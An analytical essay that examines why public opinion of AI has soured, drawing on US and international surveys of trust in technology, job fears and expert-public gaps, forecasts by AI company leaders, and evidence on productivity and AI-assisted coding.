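The Center for the Digital Future at the University of Southern California has surveyed Americans about digital technology for a quarter of a century, longer than anyone else. Its founder, Jeffrey Cole, began in 1999–2000 by asking whether new communications technologies such as the internet, pagers and mobile phones had made the world a better place, a worse place or neither. Cole reports in *Does the Internet make the world a better place?* that 65% said better and 8% said worse in 2000. The share saying better fell to 56% in 2009, 51% in 2013 and 41% in 2023.

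Cole blames lost privacy, scams and bullying in the late 2000s, then the effect of social media on teenagers, then misinformation and political rancour after 2016. The survey does not test his interpretations, but they match how some people describe their own experience. Robert Thomas, a 78-year-old retired psychologist interviewed in the same New York Times article as Quinn, said he had once eagerly awaited the personal computer and the iPad, but that things had since felt out of control. He also said that ChatGPT had written a beautiful speech for his wife's birthday.

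Between 2000 and 2009, most of the people who stopped answering "better" moved to "neither", and only a couple of points went to "worse". Saying that a technology has made no difference, after years of hearing that it would change everything, is about as close to pure disappointment as a poll can record. Of the 24 points that "better" lost, 14 were gone by 2013, when technology companies were still popular, so Americans seem to have lost enthusiasm for the products some years before they lost it for the companies.

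Pagers disappeared, so by 2008 the centre had changed the examples in its question, and Cole says that it added social media and tablets. Naming social media might by itself lower the score. Axios' *Trust in tech erodes along partisan, economic lines* (2022) reports, citing the communications firm Edelman, that trust in the technology sector falls by nearly 10 points when people in rich countries count social media as part of it. The 2018 version of the question, as the centre printed it, named the internet, mobile phones and tablets but not social media, so the problem may not affect every year.

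Americans seem to have turned against something much narrower than technology as a whole. In the table at the start of this section, the internet scored 69% in 1999 and 65% in 2026, and the mobile phone held up about as well. In an earlier YouGov poll of 7,481 adults, 64% said the invention of the internet had been good for humanity and 62% said so of the smartphone, but only 38% said so of social media. In 2026, 49% thought technology as a whole had a positive effect on society and 26% thought its effect was negative. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 62% thought its effect on their own lives was positive and 11% thought it was negative.

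AI sits close to social media on this list and far from computers. Both AI and social media also do better when the question is about people's own lives. 30% said AI had been good for them and 26% said it had been bad, compared with 35% and 30% for social media. A dislike carried over from computers or the internet wouldn't explain AI's score, because people don't dislike either. They may have carried over a dislike of social media, but the published totals can't confirm this because they don't show whether the same individuals gave both a bad rating.

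### Trust in the companies

Pew, Edelman and Gallup have each asked Americans a different question about technology companies. The table shows the percentage who said technology companies had a positive effect on the country (Pew), who said they trusted the technology sector to do what is right (Edelman), and who said they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies (Gallup).

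| Year | Pew: positive effect | Edelman: trust the sector | Gallup: confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | 78 | – |
| 2015 | 71 | 73 | – |
| 2019 | 50 | – | – |
| 2020 | – | – | 32 |
| 2021 | – | 57 | – |
| 2025 | – | 63 | – |
| 2026 | – | – | 20 |

The main evidence for the techlash comes from Pew Research Center's 2019 report *Americans much less positive about tech companies' impact on U.S*. In four years, positive views of that impact fell by 21 points and negative views almost doubled, from 17% to 33%. The fall was similar in both parties, although Democrats remained 10 points more positive than Republicans. Edelman's figures for 2012 and 2021 come from Brookings' *Techlash continues to batter technology sector*, which describes a steep drop in confidence in the first year of the pandemic. People were then working, studying and seeing doctors through their screens, and the commentary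 argues that this usefulness should have raised confidence. Confidence fell instead, which is a reason to doubt that usefulness will raise confidence in AI.

*Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, raises a fair objection to the usual story by arguing that technology was losing trust along with other institutions. In the 2019 Pew survey, Americans had also become more negative about churches, colleges and the media, and technology companies still ranked second among the institutions listed.

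Recent data make it harder to explain anxiety about AI as general distrust. In Gallup's annual ratings of 14 core institutions, average confidence was 27% in both 2022 and June 2026. But in the year to June 2026, the share of people with very little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 32% to 41%. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* describes this surge as unique among the institutions rated. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a recent poll in which voters named big technology companies over big government as the greater threat to the country. One of the pollsters, Chris Anderson, attributed the change partly to AI entering daily life. If he is right, AI is partly causing distrust of technology companies, whereas the general-distrust explanation requires existing distrust to cause anxiety about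 AI.

In Edelman's surveys, by contrast, American trust in the technology sector rose for a while. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) puts it at 63%, six points above 2021. It was probably even lower in 2022 than in 2021, since Edelman told Axios in 2022 that trust had fallen by 24 points in a decade, which would put it near 54% if the decade began in 2012. There is no new American figure for 2026, but Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports a fall of three points worldwide. Trust in the sector was therefore recovering, or at least no longer falling, in the years when worry about AI jumped and then stayed high, which adds to the evidence that this worry is not merely a continuation of the techlash.

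In the same 2025 survey, only 32% of Americans trusted AI, about half the share that trusted the technology sector. People also distinguish between parts of the sector, and the techlash was mostly a backlash against platforms. In Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*, from August 2025, 59% viewed the computer industry positively, the second-highest rating among 25 industries, which averaged 38%. The year before, 52% viewed it positively and 16% negatively (Gallup, 2024). When Gallup asked separately about the internet industry in 2021, 40% viewed it negatively and 35% positively.

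One good result in Edelman's data supports the general distrust explanation, though the data cover many countries and not only the US. People with a strong sense of grievance against government, business and the wealthy were 22 points less trusting of AI than people with little. Party loyalty matters too. Pew and Edelman found that Democrats trusted technology more than Republicans did in 2019 and 2022, but in June 2026 Gallup found Republicans more confident in large technology companies. Gallup says Republicans usually lead in its own series, so the pollsters may disagree about whether trust in the companies has switched parties, as worry about AI did.

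### Distrust as an inference

IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) quotes Nathaniel Persily as saying that "Disruption has winners and losers" and that people judge AI by the last twenty years of technology. That period starts in 2006, about when Cole's figures begin to fall. Whether it is sensible to judge AI by earlier technology depends on how much a bad product should lower a person's confidence in its makers. A small calculation helps answer that.

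Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone is 70% sure that big technology firms reliably deliver benefits. Any given product has a 20% chance of turning out harmful if the firms are reliable, and a 60% chance if they are not. The probability that the firms are reliable and a product turns out harmful is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability that they are unreliable and it turns out harmful is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If one product does turn out harmful, the person's confidence in the firms should fall to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.18), or about 44%. After a second harmful product, the same calculation starting from 44% gives about 21%.

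A believer has become a sceptic after two bad products, without any prejudice. The sceptic's estimate of the chance that a new product will be harmful has also risen, from 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 32%, to 0.21 × 0.2 + 0.79 × 0.6, or about 52%. Such a person could be more worried than hopeful about AI on the day of its release, knowing only who was selling it.

Trust also comes back slowly. In this example, a product is good 80% of the time if the firms are reliable and 40% of the time if they are not, so each good product doubles the odds that they are reliable. Each harmful product had cut those odds to a third of their previous value. Three good products in a row raise confidence from 21% to about 67%, and it takes a fourth to pass the original 70%. Someone who stays wary after one or two useful chatbots may therefore be reasoning well.

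The inference goes wrong when people miscount the evidence. Facebook's mishandling of data and Instagram's effect on teenagers look like two separate failures, but one company owned both products and made money from both through advertising. If both harms had the same cause, the second adds little evidence, and confidence should stay closer to 44% than to 21%. Good products count too. The smartphone boom falls within Persily's twenty years, and most Americans like their phones. Starting again from 70%, counting one smartphone and one social network lowers confidence only to about 61%. Bad products make more news than good ones, so people who rely on headlines will tend to have less confidence than the record justifies.

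This reasoning also goes wrong when the new product comes from a different kind of company. A company that sells hospitals a system for reading scans gets paid if the scans are read correctly, and has no advertisers to please. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 25% chance that such a company behaves as the social media firms did, and otherwise gives it the 70% confidence that any firm would have got before the trouble began. Confidence in it should then be 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.75 × 0.70, or about 58%. A chatbot from Meta is almost certain to resemble the earlier products, so 21% is about right. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has no social media history and falls somewhere between the two.

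Many people do seem to make such allowances. In the 2026 YouGov survey, 74% trusted health care providers at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, while 47% trusted technology companies. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), trust in Google's Gemini rose six points while trust in xAI, Elon Musk's company, fell five and a half over the same period. Google was one of the companies criticized in the techlash, so some people are evidently willing to give such a company another chance. These averages cannot show whether memories of social media stop others from doing the same. Experiments would be needed to test that.

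## Who worries about AI, and in which countries

Americans rate both AI and social media poorly, but averages don't show whether the same people dislike both. Researchers can check this using each person's answers. They can also test whether worry about AI is concentrated among people who distrust science, business or their fellow citizens, among those who expect to lose work, or among those who get little out of AI.

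### Faith in science

Flanders and Nungsari made the largest comparison of this kind, using provisional results from the newest round of the World Values Survey, for which fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025. The survey asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and trust. Of the 40,960 respondents in 24 countries, 4,730 had never heard of AI and about 2,400 gave no usable answer. The other 33,803 called AI either good or bad for humanity, and 57% of them chose good.

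The researchers then trained a computer model to predict each person's verdict from 287 other pieces of information, mostly survey answers. They used 64% of the respondents for training, 16% for tuning and the remaining 20% for testing. The model scored 0.769, which means that in about 77% of random pairs of one person who called AI good and one who called it bad, it correctly identified which was which. A coin toss would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

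To test how much science optimism contributed, they removed the question that measures it and retrained the model. The score fell from 0.769 to 0.747, where 0.5 is chance, so losing the strongest predictor erased only about 8% of the model's advantage over chance. This is a strict test because it counts only the information that the other answers couldn't supply. People with faith in science probably also have more schooling and more respect for experts, and the model could still use those answers.

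A more direct measure gives a larger effect. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the countries into three groups by their people's values, excluding opinions of AI. They then estimated how much science optimism mattered in each group after allowing for ten other themes, such as religion and trust. The last column compares two people one standard deviation apart in science optimism, roughly the gap between an average person and someone more optimistic than five in six people in their country.

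| Countries | Called AI good, % of those with an opinion | Difference that science optimism makes |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7 | No clear difference |
| Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3 | 8.0 points more likely to call AI good |
| Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0 | 14.3 points more likely to call AI good |

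So general optimism about science does help predict which Americans or Swedes think well of AI. It predicts opinion of AI poorly in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, which had the lowest science optimism of the three country groups and the best opinion of AI. Part of that good opinion may come from who answered, since many people there, especially in Indonesia and Egypt, offered no opinion. But a further test also suggests that the pattern carries over poorly to these countries. When the researchers trained the model on 23 countries and had it predict the 24th, its average score was 0.654, but it scored below 0.55 in each of these four, little better than chance.

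Even the full model got nearly a quarter of the pairs wrong. Some of that error is probably noise, like the changes in people's answers between the two waves of the Annenberg panel, which their values could not predict. The rest could come from causes that a survey of values would miss, such as a person's job or what their employer has done with AI.

Flanders and Nungsari argue that the link between science optimism and opinions of AI is more than a tautology, because AI raises its own issues about surveillance, work and who makes decisions. That seems right, but the two survey questions are numbers 118 and 121, so most people probably answered them within a minute or two of each other. If some people were thinking about AI when they judged "science and technology", the link would look stronger than it is.

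The model was also more likely to predict a favourable view of AI for respondents who said they had confidence in social media. The American polls lack this individual-level evidence, which fits the idea that dislike of social media has spread to AI. However, confidence in social media was a leading predictor in only a small subset of countries.

### Trust in companies, governments and other people

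Distrust of companies, governments or people in general can affect views of AI in different ways. Schepman and Rodway (2023), whose work Flanders and Nungsari review, linked negative attitudes to AI with distrust of corporations, and positive attitudes with trust in general. But Molina and Sundar (2024) found that people who distrusted other humans could be more trusting of AI in content moderation, which means deciding which online posts to remove. Someone who thinks that officials are corrupt may also prefer to have a machine make the decisions.

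Results on government are mixed, perhaps for the same reason. In the World Values Survey data, people who thought their institutions competent and honest tended to think better of AI, at least outside Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. But once the model accounted for everything else, having more confidence in government than one's compatriots sometimes shifted its prediction towards "bad". Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and concluded that trust in an institution can stand in for confidence in the AI it uses. For example, a patient who trusts the hospital will tend to trust its diagnostic software. Most of the studies covered Western and Northern countries, 28% of them the United States, so this finding may apply no more widely than the one on science optimism.

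Conspiracy mentality, a tendency to suspect that hidden groups are behind events, is the broadest kind of distrust that anyone has tested. *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) measured it in 298 Americans, along with several personality traits and a 12-item scale of attitudes to AI. People one standard deviation higher in conspiracy mentality were 0.22 standard deviations less favourable to AI. Agreeableness, or being warm and trusting towards others, had a slightly larger effect in the opposite direction, at 0.27. Proneness to anxiety made no clear difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that people who worry about AI are just anxious in general. Age, sex and all nine psychological traits together explained 14% of the variation in attitudes, with conspiracy mentality contributing four of those percentage points. The sample was small, and two-thirds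 of it were men doing paid online tasks, so the study could easily have missed a weak effect of anxiety.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) gives the fullest set of effect sizes for Americans. It reports a May 2024 survey of 1,330 adults from an opt-in panel matched to the census. On scales from 1 to 7, respondents rated their concern about eight possible outcomes, such as faked election audio and robot carers, and their support for further development of AI. The table shows how many points each characteristic adds to or subtracts from these ratings when the others stay the same. "No clear link" means that the estimate was too close to zero to count as an effect.

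| | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Has used a tool such as ChatGPT | −0.26 | +0.86 |
| Trust in science, per step of 7 | −0.17 | +0.22 |
| Wants Silicon Valley free to innovate, per step of 7 | −0.17 | +0.38 |
| Wants scientists to understand all problems before release, per step of 7 | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Woman | +0.27 | −0.36 |
| Education, per step | No clear link | +0.08 |
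| Income, per step | +0.04 | No clear link |
| Religiosity, per step of 7 | +0.08 | No clear link |
| Republican or Democrat | No clear link | No clear link |

Moving from the least to the most trusting view of science takes six steps and adds 6 × 0.22, or about 1.3 points, to support for AI. The same change on the Silicon Valley question adds 2.3 points. This is weaker evidence than it looks that attitudes to AI depend on trust in its makers, because the statement people rated asked them to consider innovators who plan for the "collateral effects of AI". The statement on precaution also mentions AI. Answers to both are therefore partly opinions about AI, and only the science question measures a general outlook.

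The same problem affects much of this research. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of a probability sample of 1,506 people in Germany, conducted in June 2023. They found that "techno-optimism" and personal engagement shape people's views of AI. But the opinions they analysed were about AI, such as whether it will make daily life easier, so their techno-optimists are AI optimists. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2023) did measure scepticism about technology in general and found that it strongly predicted views of AI. One of their statements was that new technologies are more about profit than about making people's lives better. Someone who has always disliked gadgets would agree with that, and so would someone who loved them until social media disappointed them, so agreement does not show whether a person distrusts technology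 in general or feels let down by it.

### Age, sex and income

In Palm and colleagues' survey, women were more concerned than men by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Stein and colleagues found no difference by sex, and in the World Values Survey data, gender was regularly among the ten best predictors in only five of the 24 countries. The gap seems real in the United States but small compared with the differences among women or among men.

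Studies disagree about whether older or younger people are more sceptical of AI. Stein and colleagues found that older people were less favourable to AI, by 0.17 standard deviations for roughly every 11 years of age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) reports the reverse for February 2026, with older adults more often unsure. Young adults' views have soured since 2023, so Stein's result may no longer hold. Some of young adults' scepticism is about the companies. According to Gallup (2026), 20% of adults under 30 have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, compared with 27% of all adults.

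James Poulos has suggested that AI is a scapegoat for money trouble. If he is right, poorer people should like AI less. In Palm and colleagues' data, richer people were very slightly more concerned about AI, and income had no clear link to support for it. This is a rough test, because someone on a good salary can still feel that a house is out of reach, and income is an even cruder measure of satisfaction with life than of money trouble.

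### Fear for the household's jobs

In May 2026, YouGov (2026) asked members of its opt-in panel how worried they were that AI would replace jobs that they or their families depend on. The answers split almost evenly into four groups, from very worried to not worried at all. Of the very worried, 74% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who were not worried at all.

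This 39-point gap is the best evidence from individuals for the expected-harm explanation, but fear for the household's jobs accounts for at most about a third of the pessimism. Overall, 51% of YouGov's respondents were pessimistic. If everyone thought like the respondents without that fear, 35% would still be pessimistic, a drop of 16 points.

Another YouGov question divides people even more sharply. About two-thirds (64%) thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, and 69% of that group were pessimistic about AI. Since 51% of all respondents were pessimistic, the share among everyone else must be about 19% ((51 − 0.64 × 69) ÷ 0.36), a gap of 50 points. Doubting that the gains will be shared is a forecast, but people may well base it on who gained from earlier technology, which would bring it close to the disappointment explanation. The gap is also partly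 built in, because expecting AI to make everybody richer is already a positive view of its long-term effects.

Adults under 30 were the age group most worried about jobs and also the most optimistic about AI's long-term effects. In this group, 60% were at least somewhat worried about jobs they rely on, and 33% were optimistic about the long term, although pessimists still outnumbered optimists. Young people may expect AI to hurt their own careers but benefit the world later.

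### One gloomy person, two gloomy answers

The job-worry gap does not prove that fear for jobs causes pessimism about AI. Someone who is generally pessimistic may both dislike technology and expect to lose their job, and so give YouGov two gloomy answers even though neither view caused the other.

Suppose general gloom makes people both fear for their jobs and expect the worst from AI, and job fears themselves don't affect pessimism about AI. The gap in pessimism between people who are very worried about their jobs and people who are unworried then equals the difference in the share of gloomy people in each group, multiplied by how much more likely gloomy people are to be pessimistic. If gloom were 40 points more common among the very worried, and gloomy people were 50 points more likely to be pessimistic about AI, gloom alone would produce a gap of 0.40 × 0.50, or 20 points, which is half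 the gap YouGov found.

General gloom could explain all 39 points of the job-worry gap only if the two figures were something like 60 and 65 points, since 0.60 × 0.65 is 0.39. No one has measured an effect of general outlook that strong. Flanders and Nungsari found the strongest effect of science optimism among secular, cosmopolitan people, many of them Canadian. In that group, people near the top of the range of science optimism were about 35 points more likely to call AI good than people near the bottom. General gloom could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

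The gap could also arise because pessimism about AI causes fear about jobs. Someone who hates AI for what it does to art or to the local power grid may be readier to believe that it will take jobs. The comparison between 39 points and 35 also favors job worry, because YouGov's two questions are both about AI, while science optimism is a general attitude. An answer about AI will nearly always predict another answer about AI better than an answer about something else will. Controlling for more variables helps only if the survey measured the right ones well. Researchers can do better by giving randomly chosen people different information and seeing whose views change.

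### Users and experts

Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day say they are worried about it, against 50% of all adults. Daily users are 27% of the population, so the figure for everyone else must be about 51%, a gap of roughly three points. The sample was opt-in, so its margin of error can't be calculated. If disappointment were the main cause of worry, daily users ought to be noticeably calmer, since few people keep using a tool that does nothing for them.

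Enthusiasts' willingness to start using AI should by itself produce a larger gap. But 31% of employed adults in the same survey said their job requires AI, and the reluctant users among them may be offsetting the enthusiasts.

The table from Palm and colleagues helps explain why users remain worried. Judging by their label, the figures for use appear to compare people who had tried such a tool with people who had not. Users were much more supportive of developing AI, by 0.86 points, but only 0.26 points less concerned. Respondents worried most about fake photos and audio in an election, and a chatbot that writes good emails does not ease that fear. Using AI also doesn't seem to teach people much about it. When Rutgers asked respondents to mark 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample 48%, though 82% of daily users said they understood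 the basics.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that across 32 countries, 68% of Generation Z workers said AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 46% of baby boomers. Among workers on higher incomes the figure was 70%, compared with 54% among those on low incomes. Yet in the US, young adults are now more often concerned about AI than people aged 50 to 64, according to McClain and Park. This fits poorly with the disappointment explanation, because if saving time made people favor AI, young adults should be its strongest supporters. The comparison is loose, since the Ipsos figures cover workers in many countries and the US figures cover American adults.

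AI experts think far better of AI than the public does. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly review of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares Pew's 2024 survey responses from 1,013 experts and 5,410 members of the public. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Few in either group expected a positive effect on elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public).

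Experts also expect AI to advance faster than the public does. In a separate forecasting study that Stanford HAI describes, the public expected slower progress in 71% of the cases where the two groups disagreed. So expecting AI to be highly capable does not by itself cause alarm. But the experts in Pew's survey make their living from AI and expect to benefit from it. Of these experts, 39% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, compared with 64% of the public. Their optimism fits the expected-harm explanation, because they have little to fear.

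### Optimistic and worried countries

Ipsos runs a yearly online survey on AI in about 30 countries. In the 2025 round, which Stanford HAI analyses, 59% of 23,216 respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. People in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore were more excited than nervous, while people in North America and Europe tended to be less excited and more nervous. Ipsos found the same in 2026 and also counted Latin America among the optimistic regions.

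Ipsos found in 2026 that the same people are often both excited and nervous about AI. High excitement in a country does not reliably mean low nervousness. In India, the share of people who were nervous rose by 14 points in one year, while the share who were excited rose by two.

Other surveys only partly confirm this pattern. When Pew Research Center asked people in many countries about their concern and excitement over AI, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil were mainly concerned. The Brazilian result conflicts with the picture of Latin American optimism. In the World Values Survey data, Bolivia, Colombia, Guatemala and Peru are among the countries with the lowest opinion of AI. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, more urban and better educated people, which may explain some of the enthusiasm that Ipsos finds there. The Southeast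 Asian result is more reliable, since an online survey would miss few people in Singapore.

Researchers have suggested several reasons for the differences:

- **Trust in government.** In Singapore 81% trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, and in Indonesia 76%. The average across countries is 54%, and the United States came last with 31%. This fits the general-distrust explanation, but people who like AI may also be more relaxed about who regulates it.
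- **Expectations about jobs.** According to Stanford HAI, 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expect AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% in India, Nigeria, Mexico, Japan and South Korea expect it to create more than it eliminates. This fits the expected-harm explanation.
- **The economy.** Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* says that excitement seems tied to countries' economic outlooks. An economic outlook may already include what people expect AI to do for the economy, so this could be general hopefulness or a judgement about AI.
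- **Benefits at work.** In a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America, and they trusted it more. This fits the disappointment explanation. The survey was online, and the Nigerian sample was unusually urban and educated. Across whole populations, use of AI is higher in richer countries.

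Differences in general values explain little of why some countries worry about AI more than others. Flanders and Nungsari's method groups Thailand and Singapore with Sweden, Canada and the United States because their people have broadly similar views on religion, family, science and authority. But these countries' views on AI differ widely in Ipsos's surveys.

No statistical method can measure how much each cause contributes when there are only about 30 countries and the causes tend to occur together. The causes may also strengthen one another. Cremaschi and colleagues cite studies from Southern Europe and Latin America in which fear of losing jobs to AI was greatest where people had little trust in institutions. That makes sense, because workers who expect help from the state have less to fear from being replaced.

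Only 16% of South Koreans told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share in the survey, so a wealthy, technologically advanced country is not necessarily an anxious one. Good experiences at work probably do not explain this, because South Korean employees were among those reporting the least support from their employers in learning to use AI. But most South Koreans expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys. South Korea therefore fits the explanation that anxiety comes from expected harm better than the explanation that it comes from disappointment, though its low level of concern could have many other causes.

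## What AI was said to bring and what has been measured

South Koreans and Americans rely on forecasts when they say what AI will do to jobs, and many of the best-known forecasts come from the heads of AI companies. Whether the public has reason to feel let down or afraid depends on what those people predicted, by when, and what economists and doctors have measured so far.

### Promises and warnings by date

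Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made both kinds of forecast. He wrote about cures in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The following spring he spoke about programming at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and about lost jobs in an interview with Axios. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published his forecasts in two 2025 blog posts, *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made his on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, and Elon Musk made his at an investment forum in Washington. The table also includes two people who did not run AI companies. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, cites one of them, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, as an example of elite opinion. The other, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, was working part-time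 at Google in 2016.

| Forecast | Who and when | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems will work out new insights | Altman, June 2025 | 2026 | Kept |
| AI will write 90% of code | Amodei, March 2025 | September 2025 | Kept for heavy users, perhaps late |
| AI agents may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | Altman, January 2025 | End of 2025 | Unkept at most companies |
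| Hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software will outperform them | Hinton, 2016 | 2021 to 2026 | Unkept |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, and unemployment could reach 10–20% | Amodei, May 2025 | 2026 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| Biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten | Amodei, October 2024 | Five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives | Not yet due |
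| AI may help to end all disease | Hassabis, April 2025 | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| People won't be needed "for most things" | Gates, 2025 | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Work will be optional | Musk, November 2025 | 2035 to 2045 | Not yet due |

Altman's forecast about new insights came true in the year he predicted. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, cites the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize.

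His forecast about companies was premature. The economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, says in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; 冯, 2026) that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. Most have yet to apply it on any scale, and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD business school, says hospitals want more radiologists than before because a doctor with AI can read far more scans.

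The main warning is about losses of entry-level jobs by 2030, while the promised cures and free time are forecast for the early 2030s to the 2040s. Someone who believed every forecast in the table would therefore expect to lose first and gain later, and would have good reason to be anxious now, as the expected-harm explanation suggests. The dates also weaken the claim that AI companies have already broken their promises, since a cure for cancer was not expected by 2026. Still, companies risk little by making promises that are always ten years away.

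### Growth

In the Axios interview, Amodei imagined a world in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10% a year while a fifth of people have no work. Actual growth is far below 10%. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3% as of the third quarter of 2026.

Furman put the extra investment through the 284-equation model of the economy that the Federal Reserve's staff use. Spending on data centres and their equipment had climbed to 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But he assumes that three-quarters of this money goes on imports, mainly computers, which add to output abroad. That leaves about 1.3 × 0.25, or 0.3% of GDP, at home. Rising share prices also make shareholders richer and readier to spend. With that spending included, the estimated effect rises to 0.6% of GDP, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage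 points lower.

These effects come from building AI and from investors' hopes for it, and they would be much the same even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Furman leaves out any gains from using AI because he thinks the signs of them are "debatable and not large".

Such a gain would appear in productivity, or output per hour of work. According to ITIF, US productivity grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year afterwards. Furman told 冯 that growth has averaged 2.1% since the end of 2019, and that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that time.

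Economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the optimistic view of Erik Brynjolfsson, who thinks that firms are leaving the flat part of a "J-curve", in which a new technology does little for measured productivity at first, while firms reorganise around it, and raises it later. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed the conclusion of a running review in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the national figures seemed to show an effect from AI. A few months later, Carollo and colleagues concluded that most of the pickup in productivity had begun before generative AI spread. Mihov calculates that the same workers with the same equipment produced less in 2026 than before.

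There is a longer-running dispute about how big the gain will eventually be. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) places the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu on the sceptical side. In a 2024 article, he looked at the tasks AI could then perform and found it hard to foresee very large gains for the economy. AI can do many more tasks now, so the set he considered is probably too small.

Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, which would beat the postwar average. Over twenty years, output per hour would grow by 35% at 1.5% a year and by 64% at 2.5%. At Amodei's 10%, it would be nearly seven times as large. If Furman is right, the gain would be excellent by historical standards, but anyone who took Amodei's figure literally would still feel cheated.

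### A gain that shrinks on its way to the public

Generative AI has advanced furthest in programming, so that is a good place to look for gains that hardly show in the national figures. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The developers took up three kinds of AI tool: software that suggests the next piece of code, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were also using AI unnoticed.

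The table shows what developers produced after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what they would have produced without them.

| Stage | What it counts | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text written | 17.3 |
| Files | Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | Changes submitted for others to check | 2.5 |
| Projects | Separate projects worked on | 1.5 |
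| Releases | Versions published for users | 1.3 |

If a developer writes 17.3 times as many lines with AI, 16.3 of every 17.3 lines (94%) would not have existed without it. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code therefore looks about right for people who use all the tools, though these figures come from public projects and may not hold for the whole industry.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks, because people still have to check each change, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what arrives from one stage and the human effort at the next. That is fairly close to zero, the value at which extra output from one stage would be useless without more human effort at the next.

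The usual formula for combining two inputs shows how severe this is. In it, *A* is the code arriving from the stage before and *H* is the human work, and both equal 1 before AI. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, which are invented here for simplicity, output is (0.5 × *A*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³) raised to the power −1/3. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Making *A* infinite raises it by only 26%, because the term for human work does not change. If this output goes into another stage of the same kind, the gain shrinks from 26% to 10%. In practice AI helps at some of the later stages too, which is one reason releases rose by 30%.

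Developers have been publishing more new apps since mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. But the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen, and more of them attract almost no users. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones. The researchers could not tell which.

So a programmer who says AI has transformed their work and a phone owner who has noticed no change can both be right. AI experts work near the top of the table, while most other people encounter AI near the bottom. This may help explain why experts are so much more hopeful than the public about what AI will do for people at work.

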